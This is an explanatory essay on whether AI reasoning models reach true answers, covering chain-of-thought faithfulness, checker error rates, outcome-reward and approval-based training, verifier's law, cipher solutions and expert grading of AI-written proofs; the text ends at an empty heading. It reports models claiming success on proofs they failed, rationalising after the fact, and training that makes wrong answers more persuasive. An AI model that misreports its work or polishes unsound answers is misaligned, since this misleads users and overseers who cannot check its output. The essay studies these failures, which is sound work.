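# Do AI reasoning models reach true answers to hard questions, or only plausible ones?

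## What it takes to call a model's answer true

A large language model writes text a fragment at a time, having learned from a large amount of human writing which fragments tend to follow which. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Within two years such models had gone from solving exercises to doing research. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Reasoning models also give wrong answers, and the reasoning they write out for those can be just as fluent.

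Asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, an ordinary language model may simply reply "47". A reasoning model first writes that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, perhaps adds them to get 53, then writes that this counts the six multiples of 15 twice, and only then answers 47. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model by this intermediate text, usually called the chain of thought, and warns readers not to take the word "reasoning" literally. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), developers reward the model mainly in fields where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek's recipe scored only the final answer and its format, not the working.

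In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes reasoning models as ones that "show their working". The phrase suggests a school exam, where the working is the pupil's own record of how they reached the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from each other, and chains of thought as streams of synthetic text that a model produces before its answer. Whether that text is an example of such reasoning is still disputed.

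### Truth, soundness, persuasion and faithfulness

An answer is true if it matches the ground truth, which is the correct answer as established by something other than the model's own argument, such as a proof, a measurement or a later event. An argument is sound if its premises are true and each step follows from what precedes it. It is persuasive if a competent reader accepts it on reading. The written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer. Soundness guarantees a true conclusion, but truth, persuasiveness and faithfulness don't guarantee any of the other properties.

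Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the correct answer reached by an invalid method. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels a model's answer a "lucky guess" when it is correct but the reasoning is wrong or irrelevant. A grader who only compares final answers with a key will mark it right. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may also derive the right value and then round it badly or copy down the wrong multiple-choice option. The same grader will mark that nearly perfect derivation wrong.

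A persuasive argument can lead to a false answer. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, separately asked models whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and wrote a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of those answers has to be false, but a reader who saw only one would have had little reason to object. This was rare in the reasoning models of the time, occurring in well under 1% of cases for R1. A damaged argument can also persuade when its answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested AI graders on correct solutions to school arithmetic problems after steps had been deleted or shuffled. In one example, the grader solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and ignored the scrambled order. In another, it pointed out that the lines were reversed, made an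 excuse for this and gave full marks.

A sound argument may also fail to persuade anyone. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports that the public database of Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that a substantial number still have no expert vouching for them. Some of the people who submitted these proofs have said they are not qualified to judge them.

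Faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer, is the property most easily mistaken for one of the others. Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is prime. Because 91 is a common textbook example of a number that looks prime but isn't, the model may answer "no" from memory, then write that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide 91 but 7 does, since 7 × 13 = 91. The answer is true and the argument is sound and convincing, but the model didn't use that argument to reach the answer. This is usually called post-hoc rationalisation. Reasoning can also be faithful but wrong, if the model makes a mistake and the text records it accurately.

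Scanning a model's written reasoning for mistakes is a poor way to judge its answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) presents a method for tracing which steps in the reasoning lead to which conclusions. In the texts studied, 79.6% of errors never connected to the final answer, mostly because the model abandoned the line of reasoning they were in. Another 6.0% did feed into the final answer, but the answer was still correct.

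### How the ground truth arrives

If a model's reasoning cannot establish whether its answer is true, we need another way to check it. How soon one becomes available varies greatly among hard questions.

Sometimes a calculation settles the matter at once. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several complex numbers and give out as many, using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is a constant other than zero, then any two inputs that lie close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture held that in this case any two inputs at all give different outputs, so that the map can be run backwards. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian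 conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. The three outputs are

$$(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2),$$
$$z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2),$$
$$2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3.$$

A short calculation gives a determinant of −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), $1+z_1z_2$ and $4+3z_1z_2$ both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Two different inputs give the same output, so the conjecture is false. A reader can be certain of this without trusting the model or knowing how it found the formula. Finding the formula was harder than checking it. By Tao's count, the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which must be zero, while a general polynomial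 of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

Such questions, hard to solve but easy to check, are the exception. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, observe that the vast majority of open problems (questions whose answer nobody yet knows) call for a proof of a general statement, which no single object can establish. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, remains open in two dimensions. If it is false there too, another formula could settle it in an afternoon. If it is true, someone has to find a proof that covers every possible map, because no number of examples will be enough. The answer is then established once specialists have read the proof line by line, or once its author has written it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program can check each step.

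In the empirical sciences, even a flawless argument leaves a question open until somebody runs the experiment. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) gives the example of asking a model for molecules that might be worth exploring as drugs for a new disease. The model might well combine more of the literature than any chemist could, but to find out whether a molecule works, chemists must make it and doctors must try it, which takes months or years.

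Some questions have no agreed procedure for checking an answer. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a perfect copy of a person, with all the same memories, would be that person. No calculation or measurement would settle the disagreement, and some philosophers doubt that there is a fact to be found. A model can still produce an answer that a competent reader would accept, and it is hard to say what further standard that answer should meet.

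### The arithmetic of acceptance

Where the ground truth is late or costly, people rely on a checker: a person, a program or another model that accepts or rejects each answer. A checker can go wrong in two directions. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it turns away. Both errors occur in practice. One audit described in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) examined 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected and found 38.5% of them correct, most often because of a difference in language, formatting or notation. (That is a share of the rejected answers, which is a different quantity from the false rejection rate.)

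A user wants to know what share of the accepted answers are true. That share depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the model was right before anyone checked. The example below uses invented numbers for one checker, which rejects 5% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, on two sets of questions.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
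| Correct | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong | 800 | 980 |
| Correct and accepted | 190 | 19 |
| Wrong and accepted | 80 | 98 |
| All accepted | 270 | 117 |
| Share of accepted answers that are true | 70% | 16% |

The checker has not changed, and yet its approval has gone from a fair recommendation to something nearer a warning. On the harder questions there are hardly any correct answers to let through and plenty of wrong ones to leak. If $p$ is the share of answers that are correct before the check, $r$ the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate, then

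$$\text{share of accepted answers that are true}=\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

The problem doesn't show in the checker's overall accuracy. It judges 910 of the 1,000 easier answers correctly and 901 of the harder ones, so "about 90% accurate" describes it in both columns.

On the harder questions, reducing false acceptances helps much more than reducing false rejections. By the same formula, a checker that never rejected a correct answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 16% to 17%. To get that share back to 70%, the checker would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.8%. This supports Bowman's preference for a method that leaves many questions unanswered, as long as the answers it endorses are right.

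Asking the model again until a checker accepts an answer does not help either. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies this procedure. As the number of attempts allowed grows, the chance that the accepted answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers among all those the checker would accept. If the invented model gets a question right 2% of the time, an answer will pass after eight or nine tries on average, and that answer will be wrong 84% of the time.

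If anything, the table understates the checker's errors, because it keeps the error rates fixed as the questions get harder. Lu and colleagues found across 37 models that checking accuracy generally rises and falls with solving accuracy. Mistakes can also be concentrated among the wrong answers, where they do the most harm. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a misjudgement were 56 times higher if the answer was wrong.

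The same arithmetic explains why a list of successes means so little without the number of attempts. Suppose a company announces 100 answers that all passed the invented checker. About 70 are true if they came from the easier questions, and about 16 if they came from the harder ones. The two lists would look alike, but the number of attempts would distinguish them, since the first takes about 370 and the second about 855. A list can be trusted without that number only if the checker never accepts a wrong answer, because with $a=0$ every accepted answer is true whatever the value of $p$. The Jacobian counterexample stands however many failures came before it. Even then, we can't tell how often to expect another such success without knowing the number of failures.

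In mathematics, Tao complains, "successes are announced and failures are not," and developers often leave out the computing cost and the amount of human help as well. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Even when the number of attempts is known, it may not give a success rate. Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 of Erdős's problems that a database listed as open, and counted 13 as addressed. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that for eight of the 13 the project had found a solution already in the literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that the 700 were open. That leaves five apparently new solutions, or four by the count in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Another supposedly open Erdős problem, number 397, turned out to have been set in a 2012 test to select China's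 team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey, lists 50 open-problem results from AI-assisted papers but treats them as claims, since some may yet prove mistaken or already known.

Adamczewski and Bloom decided in advance which problems would count toward the success rate. Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. The scores were low partly because Bloom chose the problems for difficulty and interest, after other AI systems had already solved several of the famous ones. The models also had to deliver their proofs in Lean, so a correct argument that a model could not translate into Lean counted as a failure.

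## Three answers to the question, and the case for each

In 2026 one OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture and another solved only 3% of the problems Bloom had picked. People who know both results disagree about how far to trust the next answer. Some hold that reasoning models reach true answers and get better at it each year. Others hold that the models learn to produce whatever convinces people, which is mostly the truth on easy questions but may not be on hard ones. Still others think models become reliable where somebody can check their answers, and that elsewhere their fluency is no evidence either way. Several researchers have given arguments for more than one of these views.

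### Tracking the truth

The best-known defenders of the view that models reach true answers work at OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes reasoning models as "starting to push the boundaries of science". His colleague Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". When researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions, Bubeck attributed the collapse to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He can also point to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), which presents ten new results on long-standing open problems, each with a proof that the model had translated into Lean.

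The other half of the case is about how developers train these models. An ordinary language model learns by imitation, as Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. If people often write a certain false sentence, a model that imitates them well will write it too. Developers turn this model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and rewards for successful attempts make similar attempts more likely.

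Take a mathematics problem to which the developers already have the answer. The model writes, say, 16 solutions, which differ because it picks each fragment partly at random. A program reads off each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The method that DeepSeek used for R1 then compares each reward $R$ with the group's average $\mu$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how much the rewards vary:

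$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If four of the 16 answers are right, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, to make the text of the right solutions a little more probable and the text of the wrong ones a little less. If only one of the 16 had been right, it would have scored about +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 had been wrong, the model would have had nothing to learn from, as Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, points out about DeepSeek's training in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A model can therefore learn this way only from problems it already solves sometimes.

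The reward doesn't depend on style, so a wrong solution earns nothing even if it sounds confident. An honest "I don't know" earns nothing either, which is one reason such training can encourage guessing. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward doesn't need to be perfect, as long as pursuing it improves performance on the real task.

Rewarding right answers should produce sound methods because, over thousands of varied problems, a method that works in general earns rewards more often than a trick that fits only one problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this idea. Its main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to a right final answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose that 30% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and that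 90% of those end in the right answer, compared with 20% of the unsound ones. The average reward is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. By the formula above, a sound solution scores about +1.0 on average and an unsound one about −0.4. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

The same numbers also show that about a third of the solutions that earn the reward (0.14 out of 0.41) are unsound. Suppose a model treats 1 as a prime number and 2 as not prime. Asked how many primes there are below 20, it will count 1, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and correctly answer 8. The two errors cancel for every upper limit above 2, so the model could earn the full reward on any number of such questions. Only a different kind of question would expose the mistake, such as what the primes below 20 add up to, which the model would answer with 76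 instead of 77. So the variety of the training problems matters as much as their number.

Wen and colleagues tested their idea on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on a version of it that other researchers had trained further on problems with checkable answers. Each model had up to 1,024 attempts at problems from the AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a single right answer counted as solving a problem, the original model caught up with the trained one, given enough attempts. Other researchers had already seen this pattern and concluded that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. But with so many attempts and so few possible answers, some right answers will be lucky. When Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead however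 many attempts they allowed.

This supports the truth-tracking view, with some limits. The researchers used another AI model to judge whether the reasoning was sound, and checked only some of the hardest cases by hand. The training did not improve performance on a set of questions with a lot of physics, probably because it had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On the easier training questions, accuracy rose close to 100%, but a substantial fraction of the right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that a model may start out with biases that happen to give right answers, and that training would then reinforce them.

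Something like that happens in small models. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model about a tenth the size of Wen's on 40 kinds of task, rewarding only the final answer. To test whether the model used its written reasoning, they cut the text off at successive points and made the model answer at once. If the model gives the same answer before writing anything, the reasoning didn't produce that answer. In 19 of the 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning as training went on. On one task, which involved rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. For tasks of this sort, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

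However, on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model could do many of the other tasks without reasoning, so the reward didn't encourage it to reason well. If they are right, the finding is less worrying for hard questions, which a model usually can't answer without reasoning. They also found that showing the model a small set of good worked examples before the training largely fixed the problem.

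Another remedy is to reward more than the final answer. *VeriLogic* (2026) does this for logic puzzles in which a statement may be true, false or impossible to decide from the information given. The model earns separate rewards for the verdict that each line of argument reaches, for a formal proof that a checker accepts, and for agreement between the argument, the proof and the final decision. A lucky guess therefore no longer earns the full reward. But the checks cover only the stated verdicts and the proofs, so the sentences in between can still contain mistakes.

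The hardest part of defending the truth-tracking view is extending it from questions with an answer key to questions without one. In the summer of 2025, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* observed that models had learned mathematics largely by training on problems with short answers, and that they struggled with proofs. Then an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, which requires full written proofs. Three former medallists graded its work. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, said that achieving this result had meant going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", and that the model could now write "intricate, watertight arguments".

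A simple answer key could not have taught a model to write proofs, but it is unclear how far this skill extends beyond mathematics. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, Alexander Wei said that the team had chosen general-purpose methods "in the hope" that they would also apply to other fields. He also called mathematics a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, which is harder with poetry. Proofs are harder to mark than numerical answers, but still much easier to mark than most of what people argue about.

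### Learning what convinces

For many questions, developers have no answer key, so they ask people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They use many thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward in reinforcement learning. Truth affects this reward only as far as the raters recognise it and prefer it.

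Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve 320 right ones and 120 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 44%. Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more polished, so that they cite more sources, address likely objections and sound suitably cautious, and the raters approve 60% of them. Approval rises to 68%, but the model is still right only 40% of the time. The last column of the table shows that approval would also rise to 68% if the raters judged as they did at the start and the model became right 80% of the time.

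| Per 1,000 answers | At the start | Wrong answers polished | Accuracy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong | 600 | 600 | 200 |
| Right and approved | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| Wrong and approved | 120 | 360 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 44% | 68% | 68% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 73% | 47% | 94% |

The approval rate improves equally in both cases, so a developer who watches only that rate can't tell whether approved answers have become almost certain to be right or more likely to be wrong than before. The reward is also the same, so training will favor whichever change is easier to make. On hard questions, that may well be making wrong answers read better, since this takes no new knowledge of the subject.

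Making wrong answers more convincing also weakens the incentive to give right ones. At the start, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval from 20% to 80%. Once wrong answers are convincing enough to be approved 60% of the time, the same correction adds only 20 percentage points, a third of the original gain.

This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no wish to deceive. Experiments with human raters have found the effect, and its size depends on how well the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they approved 95% of right answers and only 2% of wrong ones, however polished, training on their approval would be close to training on truth. Developers can improve the ratings by hiring experts and giving them time and tools. The worry is greatest where no better raters exist. For example, a company that wanted a model to be good at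 moral philosophy might ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments. The model would then learn to produce arguments that philosophers find persuasive. But philosophers have long found arguments for incompatible conclusions persuasive, so some of the conclusions they approve must be false.

Training on checkable answers isn't fully separate from training on uncheckable ones, either. Wen and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback as a possible remedy when a faulty method keeps earning the reward for right answers. That would bring human raters and their weaknesses back into training.

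Kambhampati gives a different reason for doubt, which would apply even if no rater were involved. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model probably works by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the model has absorbed a huge number of written solutions, and its chain of thought works like muttering to yourself to jog your memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they help you recall something useful. The model imitates the steps of a solution while "stitching together" a plausible result. In mathematics and programming, something outside the model can then accept or reject that result, which he thinks is why models have improved so steadily in those fields.

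Kambhampati acknowledges the successes, saying of the unit distance result, "We are in wondrous times." He calls his account a working hypothesis, and much of the evidence for it comes from small models whose inner workings outsiders can study. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all acknowledged that such findings may not hold for the newest commercial systems. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whose own research found models solving visual puzzles by superficial shortcuts, told the magazine that the question still matters because people need "the right answer for the right reason" if they are to trust a model, including in fields where they can't verify the results. A shortcut that gave the right answer to a hundred checked questions may fail on one that nobody can check.

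### Depending on the check

Kambhampati's explanation of progress in mathematics and code leads to the view that everything depends on the check. The best-known statement of this view is *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which Jason Wei (not Alexander Wei) wrote while he was a researcher at OpenAI. It begins with the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, since checking usually means doing the addition again. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose in seconds that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does them good.

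People can make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. Once a competition problem has an answer key, checking each new answer takes almost no effort. A good set of tests does the same for a computer program, which someone would otherwise have to read carefully.

Jason Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He says it helps if everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes only seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely matches the answer's real quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can test any arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve improved solutions to problems of this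 kind by guessing, scoring the guesses and building on the best ones. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, and to develop a "jagged edge", far more capable on tasks that are easy to check than on the rest.

As evidence, he cites the tests that researchers use to compare models. Most are easy to check, and AI has solved most of them. But he remarks that a test lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, few of the tests he cites are hard to check, and we can't learn much from them about how models do on tasks that are. Models may do badly on those tasks, or researchers may have failed to measure how well they do.

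Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached much the same conclusion in November 2025. He called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of whether AI will master a task, because it determines how far a model can "practice". But this practice happens in training, before anybody asks the model a real question, which leaves room for the truth-tracking view. Developers need a way to check answers to the training problems, but the model may later get questions whose answers the user can't check. Medical students likewise learn from cases whose outcomes their teachers know, then treat patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Verifier's law describes the training and doesn't by itself settle whether the benefits extend to questions the user can't check.

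But most valuable work isn't easy to verify, according to *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an account of the field by the investment firm Wing VC. One way to extend training to such work is to grade it with a rubric, as many teachers grade essays. For each question, an expert or a model lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. A grading model scores the answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. Suppose somebody asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood thinner. The rubric might give five points for a warning about bleeding, three for advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist about other painkillers, and two for plain language. An answer that includes the warning and the advice but uses too much jargon would get eight out of ten.

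A rubric replaces one vague judgement with several narrower ones, which a grader is more likely to get right. It also lets developers reward an answer for being partly good. It works best when the person who writes it knows what the answer should be. Historians don't agree on why so many cities of the eastern Mediterranean fell around 1200 BC, so a rubric for that question can't give points for naming the right cause. It could give points for discussing drought, invasion and the loss of trade, for dating the evidence properly, and for dealing with rival theories, but an essay could earn all of these and still name the wrong cause. On an open question, then, a rubric can usefully reward the habits of a careful scholar, but using it to train a model's conclusions is still a form of training on approval.

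### Ciphers that confirm their own solutions

Some questions have no answer key, yet leave little doubt once answered. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter had lain unread in an online archive. The model broke the cipher in six hours, and the text described the positions of French and allied troops. Church needed to know "very little" about codes or the period. He asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo said that by mid-October, people using AI had cracked most of that list in about a month.

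Nobody alive knew what the letter said. Shapiro (2026), in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, explains how to tell whether a solution is right in such a case, using reasoning that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter always stands for one other letter. There are about $4\times10^{26}$ possible keys, or ways to pair up the letters. A wrong key will nearly always turn the message into gibberish, but with so many keys, a short message might come out as good English under a wrong one by chance.

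Shapiro works out how long a message must be to rule this out. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits of information. English is so predictable that roughly three-quarters of this, or 3.53 bits, is redundant, as anyone knows who has guessed the end of a word from its beginning. The choice among all the possible keys amounts to 88.4 bits. Dividing one by the other gives the length at which we should expect about one false solution:

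$$\frac{88.4}{3.53}\approx 25\text{ letters}.$$

Each additional letter makes a false solution more than eleven times less likely. Shapiro uses an earlier cryptologist's formula to show that 31 letters are enough for 99.8% confidence that no false solution exists, though he suggests a larger margin might be wise. Ciphers with several symbols for each letter have more possible keys and need longer messages. With a long enough message, a solution that reads as sensible English is almost certainly the true one, so a reader who checks only whether the text makes sense will have a false acceptance rate close to zero.

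Anyone with a copy of the book can check one solution from the same period. In 1653 the Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each, which nobody had managed to read. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how the model found the key in the book itself, which contains 32 petitions. The first number is 5, so the first letter of the message is the initial of the fifth word of the first petition. The second number is 3, so the next letter comes from the third word of the second petition. The second line of numbers starts again from the first petition. The result is a rhyming prayer for King Charles II in two lines of 32 letters, the second of which reads "MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF THIS LAND". The full reading is 64 letters long, whereas by Shapiro's arithmetic a chance reading would become unlikely after about six letters,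 even if the model had tried a million rules of this kind.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, saw the same strength here as in AI mathematics, "things that involve lots of searching and testing". Some of his readers were suspicious, because the British Library's copy of the book lacks the cipher. Another reader of Schneier's blog replied that a copy in the National Library of Scotland has it, and that the decoding works with an edition of 1834. The reader's word isn't worth much by itself, but nobody has to rely on it. Anyone can open the 1834 edition and count the words. (One of the 64 letters comes out right only if the Latin phrase "hinc inde" counts as a single word.)

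The model then applied a similar rule to a longer cipher of Urquhart's, with 285 numbers. Most of it came out as another royalist prayer, but nine letters in the fifth line read CONERTHTO. The model tried several explanations, such as a misprint or a shifted page, but none worked, and it reported that it couldn't explain the letters. A smoother reading would have been easy to invent, but the rule fixes each letter, so anyone who followed it would have noticed the change.

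Human scholars have been less careful where the rules allowed more freedom. Shapiro describes a literary critic who argued that Shakespeare had hidden the name of the Earl of Southampton, Henry Wriothesley, in the Sonnets, a theory published by one of the world's leading academic presses. The evidence was three lines that each contain every letter of WRIOTHESLEY twice. But about three such lines should occur by chance in the more than 2,100 lines of the Sonnets. The critic found about the same rate in sonnets by other poets and still defended the theory.

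The ciphers fit the view that everything depends on the check, but they are a favourable sample. Jaff had told the model to avoid ciphers that "could support many plausible answers", and had spent months trying other models without getting a verified solution. If the cipher were a short note in the margin of a manuscript, perhaps 15 letters long, a model could offer several readings in good English that were all consistent with it, and even a skilled reader could not tell which one the writer meant.

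### Where the views part

Every side in this debate can accept the decoded prayer and the Jacobian counterexample. They disagree about answers that are harder to check, and much of that disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure.

One question is whether skill carries over from problems with checkable answers to problems without them. If training on checkable answers teaches sound methods, models that improve on competition problems should also improve on proofs in ordinary prose and explanations of scientific data, which no simple program can grade. If they improve only where developers had an answer key, then verifier's law describes where models are reliable as well as how easily they can be trained.

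The view that models learn what convinces also predicts that wrong answers will become harder to spot as models get better, so human experts and AI checkers will approve a larger share of them. This is compatible with the truth-tracking view if wrong answers become rare even faster. In the polishing example, if 60% of wrong answers win approval, the model has to be right about 93% of the time for 95% of the approved answers to be true.

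It also matters whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer, since a sound argument written afterward is weak evidence of how well the model will answer the next question. And it matters whether a model holds back when it has no good grounds for an answer, because a reader who can't check the answer has little else to judge it by. Philosophy is the hardest case for all three views because it has no agreed way to check an answer.

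## How often are AI-written proofs right when experts check them?

Proofs in ordinary prose are a good test of whether a model's skill on problems with an answer key carries over to problems without one. No simple program can grade them, but specialists who read one closely can usually agree on whether it is correct. This test gives two rates. The solving rate is the share of all attempted problems for which the model wrote a correct proof. The share of accepted answers that are true covers only the proofs that a person or program put forward as correct. For a reader who can't check proofs, a model that proves 5% of the problems it tries and says it failed on the rest is more useful than one that proves half and presents false proofs for the other half.

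### From school contests to open problems

In early 2025, reasoning models mostly failed to write correct olympiad proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that requires full proofs. The models were tested within hours of the contest, before solutions could have entered their training data. Each model had four attempts at each problem, and human experts graded them all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25% of the marks and every other model got less than 5%, although the same models did well in contests that ask only for a final number. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas pupils who fail to solve an olympiad problem generally know it.

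At the International Mathematical Olympiad four months later, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42. OpenAI arranged its own grading, outside the official marking, and could have chosen not to publish a poor score. But Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score with official certification, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The models and contests differed, so the rise from 25% to 83% of the marks is only a rough measure of progress, but it is too large to be explained by a difference in marking.

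Olympiad problems are known to have proofs that a gifted pupil could find in an afternoon, but open questions carry no such assurance. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, whose database listed them as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, "open" meant only that Bloom had not seen a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Bubeck, who had spread similar claims, conceded the point, and Weil deleted his post.

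The answers were true, and finding them was useful. But most people would have understood the announcement to mean that GPT-5 could prove something nobody had proved before, and the answers were poor evidence of that. A grader who checks only whether each step follows will pass a rediscovered proof as well as a new one.

In a study early in 2026, Google DeepMind used its AI agent Aletheia to answer 700 Erdős problems. An AI checker rejected most of the answers, and mathematicians graded 200 of the rest. Feng and colleagues (2026) found that 137 of the 200 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have intended. For example, if a problem asks for a set of numbers in which no two members have some relation, a set with only one member may satisfy the wording but be uninformative. Only 13 answers were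 meaningfully correct, and only about five of those were new.

Of the answers the AI checker accepted, 31.5% were correct on the lenient count and 6.5% on the strict one, so a user who saw only those answers would have been wrong to believe a typical one. The figures also give a minimum for the checker's false acceptance rate. Since 63 of the 700 answers were known to be correct, at most 637 were wrong. The checker accepted at least 137 of these, or more than a fifth.

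### First Proof

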